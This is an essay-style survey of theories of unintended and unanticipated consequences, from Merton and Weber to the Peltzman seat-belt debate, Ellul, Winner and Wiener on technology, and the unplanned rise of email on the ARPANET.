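Some explanations treat the good an institution does as the reason it exists, without giving a mechanism that connects the two. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous examples, Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity and Karl Marx's claim that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. Critics have found such explanations mysterious because these purposes are generally not the explicit purposes of any individual.

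The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the best-known criticism, in work from the late 1970s and early 1980s. He argued that a benefit explains an institution only if it helps to keep the institution going, through a causal chain that one can describe. Suppose a village's annual festival strengthens friendships. Those friendships help to explain why the festival continues if they lead people to volunteer for the next one, but not if the villagers would hold it anyway to honour a saint.

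Vico and Hegel are highly vulnerable to this criticism because they infer the cause of an institution from the good it eventually did. Menger avoids it because his explanation of money does not rely on money's general benefit. He says that traders act for their own gain, with no regard for the common interest.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation against Elster, arguing that one can have good evidence that a benefit explains an institution before knowing how it does so. Naturalists before Darwin, for example, could see that animals had certain features because those features were useful, even though they could not explain why. Elster answered that a need and the institution that meets it may both be effects of some third cause. Cohen was right that an unknown mechanism may still exist. But his kind of evidence has to come from many societies, showing that the institution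 appears when it would be useful and not otherwise, and a single history, such as Rome's, cannot provide that.

Another objection is that we mostly see the orders that survived. Suppose a hundred villages drift into different customs for sharing water, and ninety of them quarrel until their fields dry up. A traveller who visits the other ten will find sensible customs that nobody planned, and may conclude that unplanned customs are usually sensible, although nine in ten failed. Admirers of language, money and common law may be making the same mistake. One can reasonably reply that the surviving customs work because the bad ones were eliminated, but this concedes that the unplanned process often produces bad customs.

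### Selection among firms and groups

Selection could also supply the causal chain that Elster asked for. In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Role of Mechanisms*, Schurz identifies reproduction, variation and selection as the three components of evolution in general. For customs, groups would have to follow different rules, pass them on, and do better or worse because of them. Schurz also observes that evolutionary scientists do not consider such an abstract outline adequate by itself.

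Firms come fairly close to meeting the conditions. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can favour profitable methods even if no manager knows which ones they are. Firms that happen to use them stay in business, and others imitate them. This could explain why a town's bakeries keep similar hours that suit their trade. But the market selects for profit, so a factory may survive because it saves money by emptying its waste into a river.

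Hayek applied a similar argument to whole societies. He believed that groups with better rules of conduct grow and attract members, and that other groups copy them, so useful rules spread even if no one understands why they are useful. The conditions for this argument are harder to meet with societies. There are far fewer societies than bakeries, they last longer, and they borrow so much from each other that it is often unclear which rule made the difference. A rule may also benefit the group while harming the person who follows it, which gives members a reason to break it long before the group's success can reward them for following it.

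Curren finds difficulties with functional-evolutionary explanations of social institutions, and argues that any invisible-hand explanation of that type would be just a special kind of aggregate explanation. If he is right, anyone who appeals to selection must still show how individual actions add up to the institution, including who copied the successful custom and what they hoped to gain from it.

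### Ends that need not change

In all these explanations, the outcome need not become anyone's end, and this is how the tradition differs from Wundt. The man with the telescope came to market wanting shoes, and he still wanted them when he took the salt, which he always meant to trade. The twenty households preferred an even mixture throughout. Vico comes closest to Wundt, because the man who marries wants his family's safety, which he did not want when he was alone. Vico treats this as the old self-love in new circumstances. For Wundt, it would matter whether the man had come to care about his children for their own sake.

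An unplanned outcome can later become an end. Families who have lived on an all-yellow street for twenty years may grow attached to its character and oppose a blue family moving in. As with Wundt's customs, their present motives would not explain how the street became yellow.

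## The sociological view: why purposive action has unanticipated consequences

Nobody expects Menger's traders or Schelling's households to foresee the pattern they jointly produce, because none of them is in charge of it. But a government that passes a law has usually stated a purpose and chosen its means, often after taking advice, so a surprising result needs explaining. Robert Merton tried to explain such results in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He observed that nearly every important social thinker had touched on the problem, including Vico, Smith and Wundt, but he thought that nobody had yet analysed it systematically.

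### What Merton counted as purposive action

Merton defined purposive action as conduct that involves a motive and a choice between alternatives. Leaving a concert to cough is purposive, for example, unlike the cough itself. The purpose need not be clear, and Merton suspected that most people's aims are hazy most of the time. The action need not be rational either, since someone who chooses poor means to an end is still pursuing it. The definition covers both individuals and organizations, but Merton expected to learn more from organizations because they tend to write down what they are trying to do.

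Strictly speaking, a consequence of an action is something that would not have happened without it. An observer therefore has to work out which later events the action caused. Merton asked, for example, how much of the then-recent rise in American production was due to government measures. The observer also has to discover what the agent intended, and people tend to claim afterwards that they meant whatever happened. Merton's example was a rider who fell off his horse and declared that he was "simply dismounting". The best check Merton could offer was whether the professed purpose fits what the person did and the situation he was in.

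Merton also warned readers not to assume that unforeseen consequences are bad ones. Popular usage has mostly ignored the warning.

### Five reasons for surprise

The most obvious reason is ignorance. The same kind of action can have different results even when conditions look alike. A head teacher may know that a later start improves attendance in most schools but not whether it will in hers. Sometimes so many circumstances interact that nobody could predict the result. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists this complexity separately, but Merton discussed it as part of ignorance. He added that time spent on finding things out is not available for anything else. A shopkeeper who studied awnings for a year before buying one would probably be worse off, despite making fewer mistakes about awnings.

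Error can occur at any stage. People may misjudge the present situation or how it will develop, choose the wrong action, or carry out the right one badly. Merton was especially interested in habit. A method that has worked before becomes automatic, and people stop checking whether conditions have changed. A shopkeeper who has always cleared old stock with a January sale may not notice that customers have begun to delay purchases until the sale.

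Merton called his next source the "imperious immediacy of interest". A person wants the immediate result of an action so much that he ignores the later ones, as when someone borrows at a ruinous rate to get through the week. Strong desire gives a person more reason to study how to get what he wants, but Merton noticed that it also makes calm study harder. His own examples were Vico's account of the family, which he considered fanciful, and Smith's investor. In both, the ignored consequences were good.

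People may also disregard consequences because they feel bound by their basic values to act. A pacifist who refuses to fight may think it irrelevant whether his refusal shortens the war. Merton added that action in one area of life has effects in neighbouring areas, and that these can in turn affect the values that prompted it, so that "the 'realization' of values may lead to their renunciation". This is close to heterogenesis of ends in the strict sense, and Merton credited Wundt, along with Hegel and Marx, with recognizing the process.

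Finally, a public prediction about human behavior can change what it predicts, whereas forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Marx predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists who spread this message encouraged workers to form unions, which bargained for better pay and so slowed the developments Marx had predicted. Merton described the opposite case in 1948 and called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

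Ignorance and error explain why people fail to foresee a result correctly when they try, while interest and values explain why they don't try. These sources overlap, since the shop with the January sale is mistaken and also doesn't know its customers' plans. The classification doesn't show how often each source operates, so nothing in the article supports the view that purposive action usually goes wrong.

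### From "unanticipated" to "unintended"

In 1936 Merton wrote almost exclusively of "unanticipated" consequences, but in the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used "unintended" as though it meant the same. Frank de Zwart, who traced the change in 2015, attributes it to Merton's interest in the functions of social practices. Merton called the intended and recognized benefits of a practice its manifest functions, and the unintended and unrecognized ones its latent functions. Because this distinction depended on what people intended, "unintended" suited his purpose better than "unanticipated". A Hopi rain dance, for example, does not bring rain, but it may have the latent function of strengthening the group's sense of identity. Merton did not show how a stronger sense of identity keeps the dance going, a gap that Elster found in other functional explanations.

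Most social scientists followed Merton's later usage. De Zwart found about 110,000 results for "unintended consequences" on Google Scholar and 15,100 for "unanticipated consequences". He argues that the change in wording hid a large class of effects that policymakers expected and accepted, which he calls "permitted outcomes". They belong in the same cell of the earlier table as the gallery visitor's tiredness at work. To explain a permitted outcome, an observer has to ask why the officials went ahead despite expecting it, rather than why they failed to foresee it.

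His best example is the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a former defence analyst, argued in 1972 that specialists had told American presidents in detail where each step into the war would lead. The presidents went on because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. Many Americans believed instead that their presidents had stumbled into the war by small steps, each of which seemed likely to be the last.

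China's one-child policy is a less certain case. In 2010 about 118 boys were born there for every 100 girls, largely because couples who wanted a son used sex selection. De Zwart relies on research by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who found that party propagandists knew some rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters. But they may have known this without expecting an imbalance as large as the later one. The later years are a clearer case, because officials could see the figures and kept the policy. De Zwart thinks that loose use of "unintended" helps people avoid blame, and Parvin and Pollock's *Unintended by Design* makes the same charge about technology design.

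### Purposes that outlive or reverse themselves

Merton's main example of basic values came from Max Weber's essays of 1904 and 1905 on the Protestant ethic. Calvinists believed that God had decided before the creation whom to save, and that nothing a person did could change this. Believers wanted to know whether they were among the saved. Their pastors told them to treat doubt as a temptation and to overcome it by steady work in a worldly calling, and success in that work came to look like a sign of grace. The same discipline forbade idleness and luxury, so believers accumulated money, which many reinvested in their businesses.

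Weber quoted John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion would undermine itself by making people industrious and frugal, and therefore rich, because riches led to pride and love of the world. By Weber's day, business no longer needed religious support. Weber wrote that the Puritan wanted to work in a calling, but "we are forced to do so". A manufacturer who will not keep up with his competitors goes out of business, whatever his religious beliefs.

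Wesley's frugal Methodist is a case of heterogenesis in the strict sense if he comes to love the money his discipline brought him. Weber's compulsion to work is not such a case by itself, because a clerk who works long hours to pay the rent wants what people have always wanted. The piety of earlier generations has only changed what he must do to get it. Weber also described people who regard earning money as a duty in itself, using Benjamin Franklin's maxims as his example. That is a new end, but most of the people who hold it did not begin the process. The same is true of Wundt's schools that gave up meat.

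Historians and economists still dispute whether Protestant discipline had the effects Weber described. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found in 2009 that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, but that higher literacy could account for most of the difference. Davide Cantoni studied 272 German cities between 1300 and 1900 and found in 2015 that the populations of Protestant cities had not grown faster. This makes the economic effect look smaller, but it does not refute Weber, because population is a poor measure of attitudes to work. If literacy was the cause, the prosperity was still an unintended result of the Reformation, because Luther wanted people to be literate so that they could read the Bible.

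The German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen turned the separation of institutions from motives into a general theory in *Urmensch und Spätkultur* ("Primitive man and late culture", 1956). He thought that human instincts are too weak to guide behaviour, and that people therefore need institutions to spare them from deciding everything afresh. An established institution sets its members tasks, which they carry out for various private reasons. A hospital porter who took the job to be near his mother still moves the patients. In time, members may treat the institution's survival as an end in itself.

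As long as the porter works at the hospital only to be near his mother, his work involves no heterogenesis in the strict sense. If she moves away and he joins a campaign to save the hospital from closure, his work there has probably given him a new end, whatever the founders' motives were.

Gehlen also believed that people first kept animals for ritual reasons. He reasoned that wild sheep and cattle yield little wool or milk, and that the benefits of breeding them came too many generations later to have motivated anyone. The argument is reasonable for wool and milk but not for meat, which a captive animal supplies at once. Melinda Zeder and Brian Hesse reported in 2000 that herders in what is now Iran, about 10,000 years ago, killed most male goats young and kept the females longer, as people do when they manage a herd for meat. We cannot tell from the bones what the very first herders wanted,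 but this evidence leaves little need for a ritual explanation.

The Italian Catholic philosopher Augusto Del Noce used the term *eterogenesi dei fini* for revolutions that bring about what they opposed. His main case, set out in *Il suicidio della rivoluzione* ("The suicide of the revolution", 1978), was Marxism. He argued that Marxism combines a criticism of supposedly eternal values as products of their time with a faith in a just society to come. The criticism weakened religion and traditional morality, which revolutionaries saw as supports of the bourgeois order, but it applied equally to their own faith in the revolution. In Del Noce's view, this left a society with no ideals beyond comfort and enjoyment, more thoroughly bourgeois than the one they had set out to overthrow.

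This would be a perverse effect. It would also be heterogenesis in the strict sense if the revolutionaries' own ends changed. Del Noce thought they did, and expected the Italian Communist Party to become a mass party of secular individual rights. Even then, some of the change would have come from working out what Marxist doctrine implied, not from the effects of the revolutionaries' actions.

Del Noce's evidence is an interpretation of ideas, which does not separate Marxism's contribution from other causes. The Dutch churches lost members quickly from the 1960s, although the Netherlands had only a small communist party. Rising incomes and television reached both Italy and the Netherlands.

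### Does intervention usually backfire?

Even if every intervention has unintended effects, it does not follow that interventions usually make matters worse. Stories like Del Noce's encourage this inference, which is sometimes called the law of unintended consequences. But some unintended effects are welcome, and many harmful ones have nothing to do with the intervention's aim. Even an effect that works against the aim may cancel only part of the benefit.

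American drug regulation is an example of harm that is not obviously perverse. A 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated that about 40 new drugs a year would have reached the market if the earlier trend had continued, but only 16 did. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter from a Canadian think tank sympathetic to his work, presents this as a clear case of unintended consequences. If Peltzman's estimate is right, the loss to patients may have been large. But the missing drugs were a side effect of achieving the law's aim, which was to keep ineffective drugs off the market. By Peltzman's own account, the law may have halved their share, from 10 per cent to 5.

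Albert Hirschman analysed the popular inference in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He read two centuries of attacks on reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and found three recurring arguments. Critics claimed that a reform would achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), achieve nothing (futility), or endanger some earlier gain (jeopardy). Opponents of the English poor laws, for instance, argued that relief created the poverty it was supposed to relieve, and Charles Murray argued much the same about American welfare in 1984. Hirschman thought the perversity argument attracted critics partly because it let them profess to share the reformers' goal.

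Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they are as common as critics claim. He argued that policymakers act repeatedly and in small steps, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a perverse effect. He also gave examples of welcome side effects, such as men learning to read during compulsory military service. The perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, because a reform that makes things worse is evidence that policy can change them.

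An argument that critics overuse may still be true in a particular case, so Hirschman's history cannot settle any single dispute. His point about correction is sound for a parking charge, which a council can reverse within months, but weaker for a dam or a war. De Zwart adds that officials who notice a perverse effect may choose to accept it.

### Car safety rules and seat belts

The best-known evidence for perverse effects comes from another Peltzman study, published in 1975. In the mid to late 1960s the American government required carmakers to fit several safety devices, including seat belts, steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that without these devices annual road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher. Peltzman suspected that drivers who felt safer would take more risks.

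To test this, he estimated how the death rate between 1947 and 1965 had varied with factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers. He then used these relationships to predict the rate from 1966 to 1972 without the rules. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), he recalled that his research assistant compared the predicted and actual rates and could find no benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, and Peltzman concluded that the two changes almost exactly offset each other. Peltzman (1975) was more cautious in a longer account, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, which described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

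If Peltzman was right, the drivers' response was a perverse effect, but not heterogenesis in the strict sense. A driver who speeds up because a crash has become less dangerous still has the same aim as before, to arrive sooner without getting hurt.

The method depends heavily on the prediction. If some other cause of road deaths grew after 1965, the calculation attributes the extra deaths to the safety rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to Peltzman's use of such broad totals. Once he accounted for motorcycles' share of the deaths and removed measures he considered unsuitable, the same kind of model indicated that the rules had saved lives. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that Peltzman's equations for changes over time were unstable, and that his comparisons between states gave different results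 for important factors.

Later studies mostly found a smaller response from drivers, or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting behaviour. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the standards had prevented some 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Cars that met the standards also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, although they should have killed more if the standards had made drivers reckless.

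Laws requiring people to wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had passed one. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav combined records of deaths with surveys of belt use in every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at people in cars, whom belts protect, and at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belt use can affect only by changing how others drive.

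People may be more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts look harmful. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between states. They then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. This second step assumes that states did not time their laws in response to recent deaths, and Cohen and Einav found no sign that they had. The table shows the change in deaths per mile travelled associated with a 10 per cent rise in belt use, such as from 50 to 55 people in every hundred.

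| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing all states and years | 1.1% more deaths | 1.6% more deaths |
| Comparing each state with itself | 0.5% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Using only changes caused by the laws | 1.3% fewer | 0.4% fewer, but indistinguishable from no change |

The apparent harm from seat belts in the first row disappears when each state is compared with itself over time. Without that comparison, the figures look like strong support for Peltzman, and even like evidence that belts kill the people who wear them.

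The last figure for people outside cars is uncertain, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2.8 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. Roughly 5,000 of them died each year, so even the top of that range would mean only about 100 extra deaths. About 35,000 people died in cars each year, and the central estimate implies about 470 fewer of these deaths, even after allowing for any extra crashes that careless drivers caused. These results are therefore compatible with some offsetting behaviour, but not with the complete offset that Peltzman found.

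Seat-belt laws still did less than officials expected. The government estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav put the figure at between 1,500 and 3,000. In one version of their analysis, deaths outside cars rose by roughly 8 per cent in states whose laws let police stop a driver merely for not wearing a belt. This rise remained unexplained, and it disappeared in another version.

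In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019, adding years in which 21 more states began letting police stop drivers solely for not wearing a seatbelt. These stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 per cent, and most estimates of their effect on deaths among people outside cars were close to zero. With the extra years, the unexplained rise was no longer statistically significant. A few other versions of the analysis did fit Peltzman's theory, particularly some that gave more weight to populous states.

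Peltzman studied a package of safety devices that carmakers had to install, while Cohen and Einav studied laws about using one of them, the seat belt. Still, their figures make part of his explanation less likely. Just before each state's law took effect, only 16 per cent of people in New York and 10 per cent in Kansas wore belts. If belt use was that low around 1970, few drivers can have felt safer because of the belts in new cars. The other devices protected drivers automatically, so they could have had the effect that Peltzman described.

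### How common are perverse effects?

With a good comparison, studies like these can show whether one policy had a perverse effect and roughly how large it was, but not how often policies backfire, because researchers do not choose policies at random. Economists are more likely to study a rule that might be killing pedestrians than one that works as intended. Some failures also go unstudied, since an agency has little reason to pay for proof that its programme does harm. A count of published cases could therefore overstate or understate how often policies backfire.

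To estimate the frequency, researchers would need a list of policies chosen without regard to their results, with aims recorded beforehand and a comparison group for each. Otherwise, Merton's two problems, attributing effects and establishing purposes, would recur for every policy. The closest existing list covers small programmes rather than laws. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American group that promoted rigorous evaluation, reviewed randomized trials of 90 educational programmes that a federal research institute had commissioned. Eleven had clearly positive effects, and the other 79 had weak effects or no positive ones. Some of the 79 may have been harmful, but most seem to have changed little, which is closer to Hirschman's futility than to perversity.

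Some programmes do backfire. In several American states, officials took teenagers at risk of offending to visit prisons, where inmates described life inside to frighten them. Anthony Petrosino and his colleagues combined the results of randomized trials and found that teenagers who went were more likely to commit crimes afterwards than those who did not.

Trials of this kind usually follow people for months or a few years, which is too short to detect a process like the one Weber described, which took generations. Researchers also cannot randomly assign a religion to whole societies. The evidence on perverse effects is therefore strongest for narrow, recent policies with outcomes that are easy to count. For revolutions and religious movements, historians have to rely on comparisons between a few countries that differed in many other ways.

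## The view that technology outruns its makers' purposes

Merton traced unanticipated consequences to the people who act, particularly to what they don't know, take for granted or would rather not think about. Other twentieth-century writers traced them to the technology itself. They argued that a large technical system can stop serving the ends people built it for, even if everyone involved is careful and well informed. They disagreed about what escapes control and who loses it.

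### Efficiency in place of choice

The French sociologist and theologian Jacques Ellul made the most sweeping claim, that the human being is "no longer in any sense the agent of choice". His 1954 book, which appeared in English as *The Technological Society*, uses "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including advertising and office filing as well as machinery. The American political theorist Langdon Winner sets out the steps of Ellul's argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). People once argued about ends such as justice and happiness. As their methods improved, they began to treat these ends as settled and to look only for the most efficient means. A comparison of results then settles every decision, which leaves people nothing to choose.

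Suppose a town council has to choose between two ways of cleaning its water, and one costs a third less for the same purity. The councillors vote, but once they have seen the figures the vote is a formality. The new plant needs sensors, trained operators and a supply of chemicals, and each of these also has a cheapest adequate option. Ellul thought that techniques multiply in this way, each creating problems that require the next. In his view, no one controls the choice of the next method any longer, because an engineer is no freer than a councillor to prefer the less efficient option.

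Merton wrote in his foreword to the English edition that technique "transforms ends into means" and also turns means into ends, so that people come to value know-how for its own sake. Mars Hill Audio reproduces the passage.

Ellul's argument holds only if efficiency is a single quantity. But the cheaper water plant may be noisier, or depend on one foreign supplier, and somebody has to decide how much that matters. People also sometimes refuse the next step, as the US Congress did in 1971 when it stopped funding a supersonic airliner, although Britain and France were already flying Concorde prototypes. Ellul could answer that supersonic flight burned too much fuel to be efficient. But if whatever people choose counts as efficient, the theory can't be refuted and no longer predicts what they will choose.

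### More than anyone can imagine

In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The obsolescence of human beings", 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that people can now make more than they can imagine, the reverse of utopians, who imagine a world they cannot make. His main example was the nuclear bomb. A crew can kill a hundred thousand people in one flight, but nobody can picture that many deaths, let alone grieve for them. He denied that the bomb was a means to anything, because its effects would destroy whatever end its owners had in mind.

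In Anders's view, people still decide to build and drop bombs, but they can no longer grasp what they are doing. Designers, pilots and voters have therefore lost the fear or remorse that might have stopped them. More information would not help, because they may already know the casualty figures.

Later research supports part of this. In experiments that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people gave more money to help one named hungry girl than to help millions of people described in statistics. Feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of people affected. The statistics described food shortages, so this limit is not peculiar to modern weapons, though technology makes it more dangerous by increasing what a few people can do in a short time. The limit doesn't always prevent foresight. In June 1945 a group of scientists on the American bomb project,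 led by James Franck, warned their government that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race.

### Means that reshape their ends

Winner accepted that every technology begins with a purpose and that people want, decide and act at every stage. He claimed that people often change the purpose to suit the equipment, and he called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

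People can carry the standards of their work into the rest of life. Speed matters on an assembly line, but Winner noticed that people had begun to admire it everywhere, as in the fashion for speed-reading courses. Measurement can also change what people value. American colleges selected students partly by multiple-choice tests, which could not measure writing, and teachers warned the testing organization that schools would stop valuing writing. The effect could be reversed, since the College Board added an essay to its main test in 2005, though it later dropped the essay.

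A general need can also become a need for particular equipment. A woman who wants to talk to her sister comes to need a telephone, and therefore a national network to connect it to. If she wants the network only to reach her sister, this is not heterogenesis of ends in the strict sense, because her end is the same and only the means have become more elaborate. A better example is someone who took a speed-reading course to get through his paperwork and now cannot bear to read a novel slowly.

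Winner thought that large systems could also escape the control of the institutions that should direct them. A system with many interdependent parts needs planning, and its planners dislike anything they cannot predict, including customers' tastes and legislators' decisions. They therefore buy suppliers, sign long contracts and influence the politicians who regulate them, as American railways and oil companies did. In his view, the public has lost its say, both as buyers and as voters, over what the system is for.

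But a railway that lobbies Congress has managers and shareholders who expect to gain from it. If control has only passed from the public to them, this is an ordinary struggle for power. To show more than that, one would have to replace the managers with people who had different aims and see whether the system still behaved the same way. The Russian Revolution came close to such a test. In 1914 Lenin had called the American engineer Frederick Taylor's methods of managing factory work "man's enslavement by the machine". In 1918, with a ruined economy to run, he recommended that Soviet industry try Taylor's methods. This gives Winner some support, although Lenin also had his own reasons for wanting higher output.

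### Machines too fast to correct

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) made a narrower claim that is easier to check. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because it acts faster than they can judge what it is doing. They may understand it only after the harm is done, for example when a car has already hit a wall.

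His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight. At intervals it went through the record of past games and recalculated the weights to fit the won games better than the lost ones. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it.

The designer of such a machine no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its results, and the user may get no chance to intervene. Even a machine that is not especially fast can cause trouble if its owner learns of the results too slowly. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and news of poor sales reaches him so late that he goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised anyone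 who starts a machine he cannot interrupt to be quite sure that he has given it the purpose he really wants, and this advice applies whether or not machines have purposes of their own.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a rebuttal in the same journal a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and produces nothing that people have not put into it. This is compatible with most of what Wiener feared, because Samuel wrote the rule for adjusting the weights but could not foresee all the moves it would lead to, and he could still lose to the program.

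On 1 August 2012 a faulty software installation at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop them, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million. The software could not learn, so Wiener's point about speed holds even for simple machines. But Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. Better procedures could have prevented the loss, even though staff could not have reacted fast enough once trading began.

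### How the ARPANET acquired a new purpose

The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, is an example of a system whose purpose changed. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for it. In the 1960s most computers could not run each other's programs, so researchers kept rewriting software that already existed elsewhere. *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), a report by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that designed the network's switching computers, lists two main objectives. One was to learn how to connect computers in ways that allowed many kinds of interaction, and the other was to make computer research more productive by sharing resources. By December 1969 the network linked four sites.

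In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, who worked at the same firm, created network mail by combining a program for leaving messages on a single computer with one for copying files between computers. *The Evolution of ARPANET email*, a history thesis (Hardy 1996), calls its creation "completely unanticipated". This is slightly overstated, because Lawrence Roberts, who directed the project, had mentioned messages between people in a 1967 paper, though he did not consider them an important reason to build a network of scientific computers. J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had each headed the ARPA office responsible, also published an article in 1968 on the computer as a communication device. The planners were therefore aware that mail was possible, but they did not intend it or anticipate its success.

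How quickly email came to dominate is less certain than popular histories suggest. Hafner and Lyon (2009), in *Email History*, write that Stephen Lukasik of ARPA commissioned a 1973 study that found email made up three-quarters of all traffic. Lukasik himself dated the study to 1974 and attributed it to MITRE, a non-profit research company. Gizmodo's *In the 1970s Email Was Special* also relies on an interview with him. A historian of computing searched for the study during a discussion of the figure on the SIGCIS mailing list (2020) and found no details beyond such recollections.

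Other participants remember the traffic differently. Robert Kahn, who helped design the network, recalls in History of Computer Communications' *Early Surprises* that people probably used mail most often, but that some other uses probably transmitted more data. In the Internet-history mailing list's *questions on arpanet*, one contributor remembers hearing that most traffic came from Telnet, a program for logging in to a distant computer. Some of these memories may be compatible. If people send nine messages of 1,000 characters and one file of 100,000, mail accounts for 90 per cent of the transfers but only about 8 per cent of the characters.

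The change in what people wanted from the network is better documented. Hardy points to Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a network for sharing large memories and sophisticated programs, and in 1978 wrote with Albert Vezza that sharing information was the most important kind of resource sharing. But Licklider's 1968 article shows that his ideas had begun to change before network mail existed, so other users are better examples. By 1975 about 70 researchers had formed a group to discuss mail, and in 1977 the network adopted an official standard for it. People who had joined to use distant computers were now working to improve a service that nobody had planned, which is heterogenesis of ends in the strict sense. In an interview quoted on SIGCIS, Lukasik recalled that Defense Department auditors objected to the result because building communication systems was another agency's job.

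It is harder to establish that mail became a reason to extend the network. Olografix's *Talking Headers* states that growth "exploded with the advent of e-mail". According to Bolt Beranek and Newman, the number of nodes, or switching computers, rose from 18 in September 1971 to 40 two years later and 57 by July 1975. Traffic between nodes rose just over tenfold between August 1972 and July 1977. But the original plan provided for 19 nodes, and the traffic totals do not separate mail from other uses.

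CSNET, a later network, provides clearer evidence. The US National Science Foundation began to fund it in 1981, mainly for computer science departments without access to the ARPANET. By then mail alone was reason enough to connect a department. One of CSNET's services, which used ordinary telephone lines, carried mail but did not let people log in to distant machines.

This history fits Wundt's account better than Ellul's. Tomlinson wrote a mail program without being told to, and people used it because they liked it. Users took over from the planners in deciding what the network was for.

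### What users and interests decide

The British sociologist Trevor Pinch and the Dutch sociologist Wiebe Bijker thought that technology generally develops through such choices. In a 1984 article they argued that a device has no purpose apart from what particular groups see in it. In the 1870s and 1880s athletic young men enjoyed the high-wheeled bicycle as a daring sport. Many women and older men saw it as a dangerous way to travel, and makers eventually offered them a lower "safety" bicycle. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it began to win races, and then they wanted it for speed.

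On this view, talk of technology escaping human control hides the role of the groups who steered it. But the tyre also shows a limit to this view. It was faster whatever the cyclists thought of it, and they accepted it once they had seen its speed in a race.

Winner replied in 1993 that such studies focus on the groups who influenced a design and leave out those who had no say. He also complained that they largely ignore what a technology does to people after they adopt it. A family in a suburb with no buses and no shops within walking distance cannot refuse a car as easily as a cyclist can refuse a new tyre, whatever cars mean to them.

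The American historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position. He concluded from his research on electric power systems that people can shape a young system fairly easily, but that an established one has machinery, debts, trained staff and loyal customers, which all favour continuing in the same direction. He called this momentum. Momentum can look like autonomy, but a war, a slump or a determined government can still change the system's course. David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma about controlling new technology starts from a similar observation.

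Hughes's 1969 study of the German chemical industry describes a case of momentum. Before the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen at very high pressure. After the war it had engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry, and its managers looked for other uses for them. The company made methanol, and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with imported oil, and in December 1933 BASF, by then part of IG Farben, accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

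In this example of reverse adaptation, one can name the people responsible. Managers chose every step, but their existing plant and skills made some choices much easier than others. Hughes's account also leads to the rough prediction that a system's purposes should change more easily while it is young. The ARPANET fits this prediction, since it was two years old when Tomlinson wrote his program.

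### Repairing the damage

Even if a system escapes its makers' purposes, people may be able to deal with the results. In Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that they usually do so with better technology. He accepts that inventions "bite back", partly because people often get a technique to work before they understand why it works. One of his examples is the ammonia process, which by 2000 supplied about half the nutrients in the world's crops. But nitrogen from fertilizer also feeds algal blooms that leave "dead zones" in coastal waters. Mokyr answers that people, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, learn and correct their mistakes.

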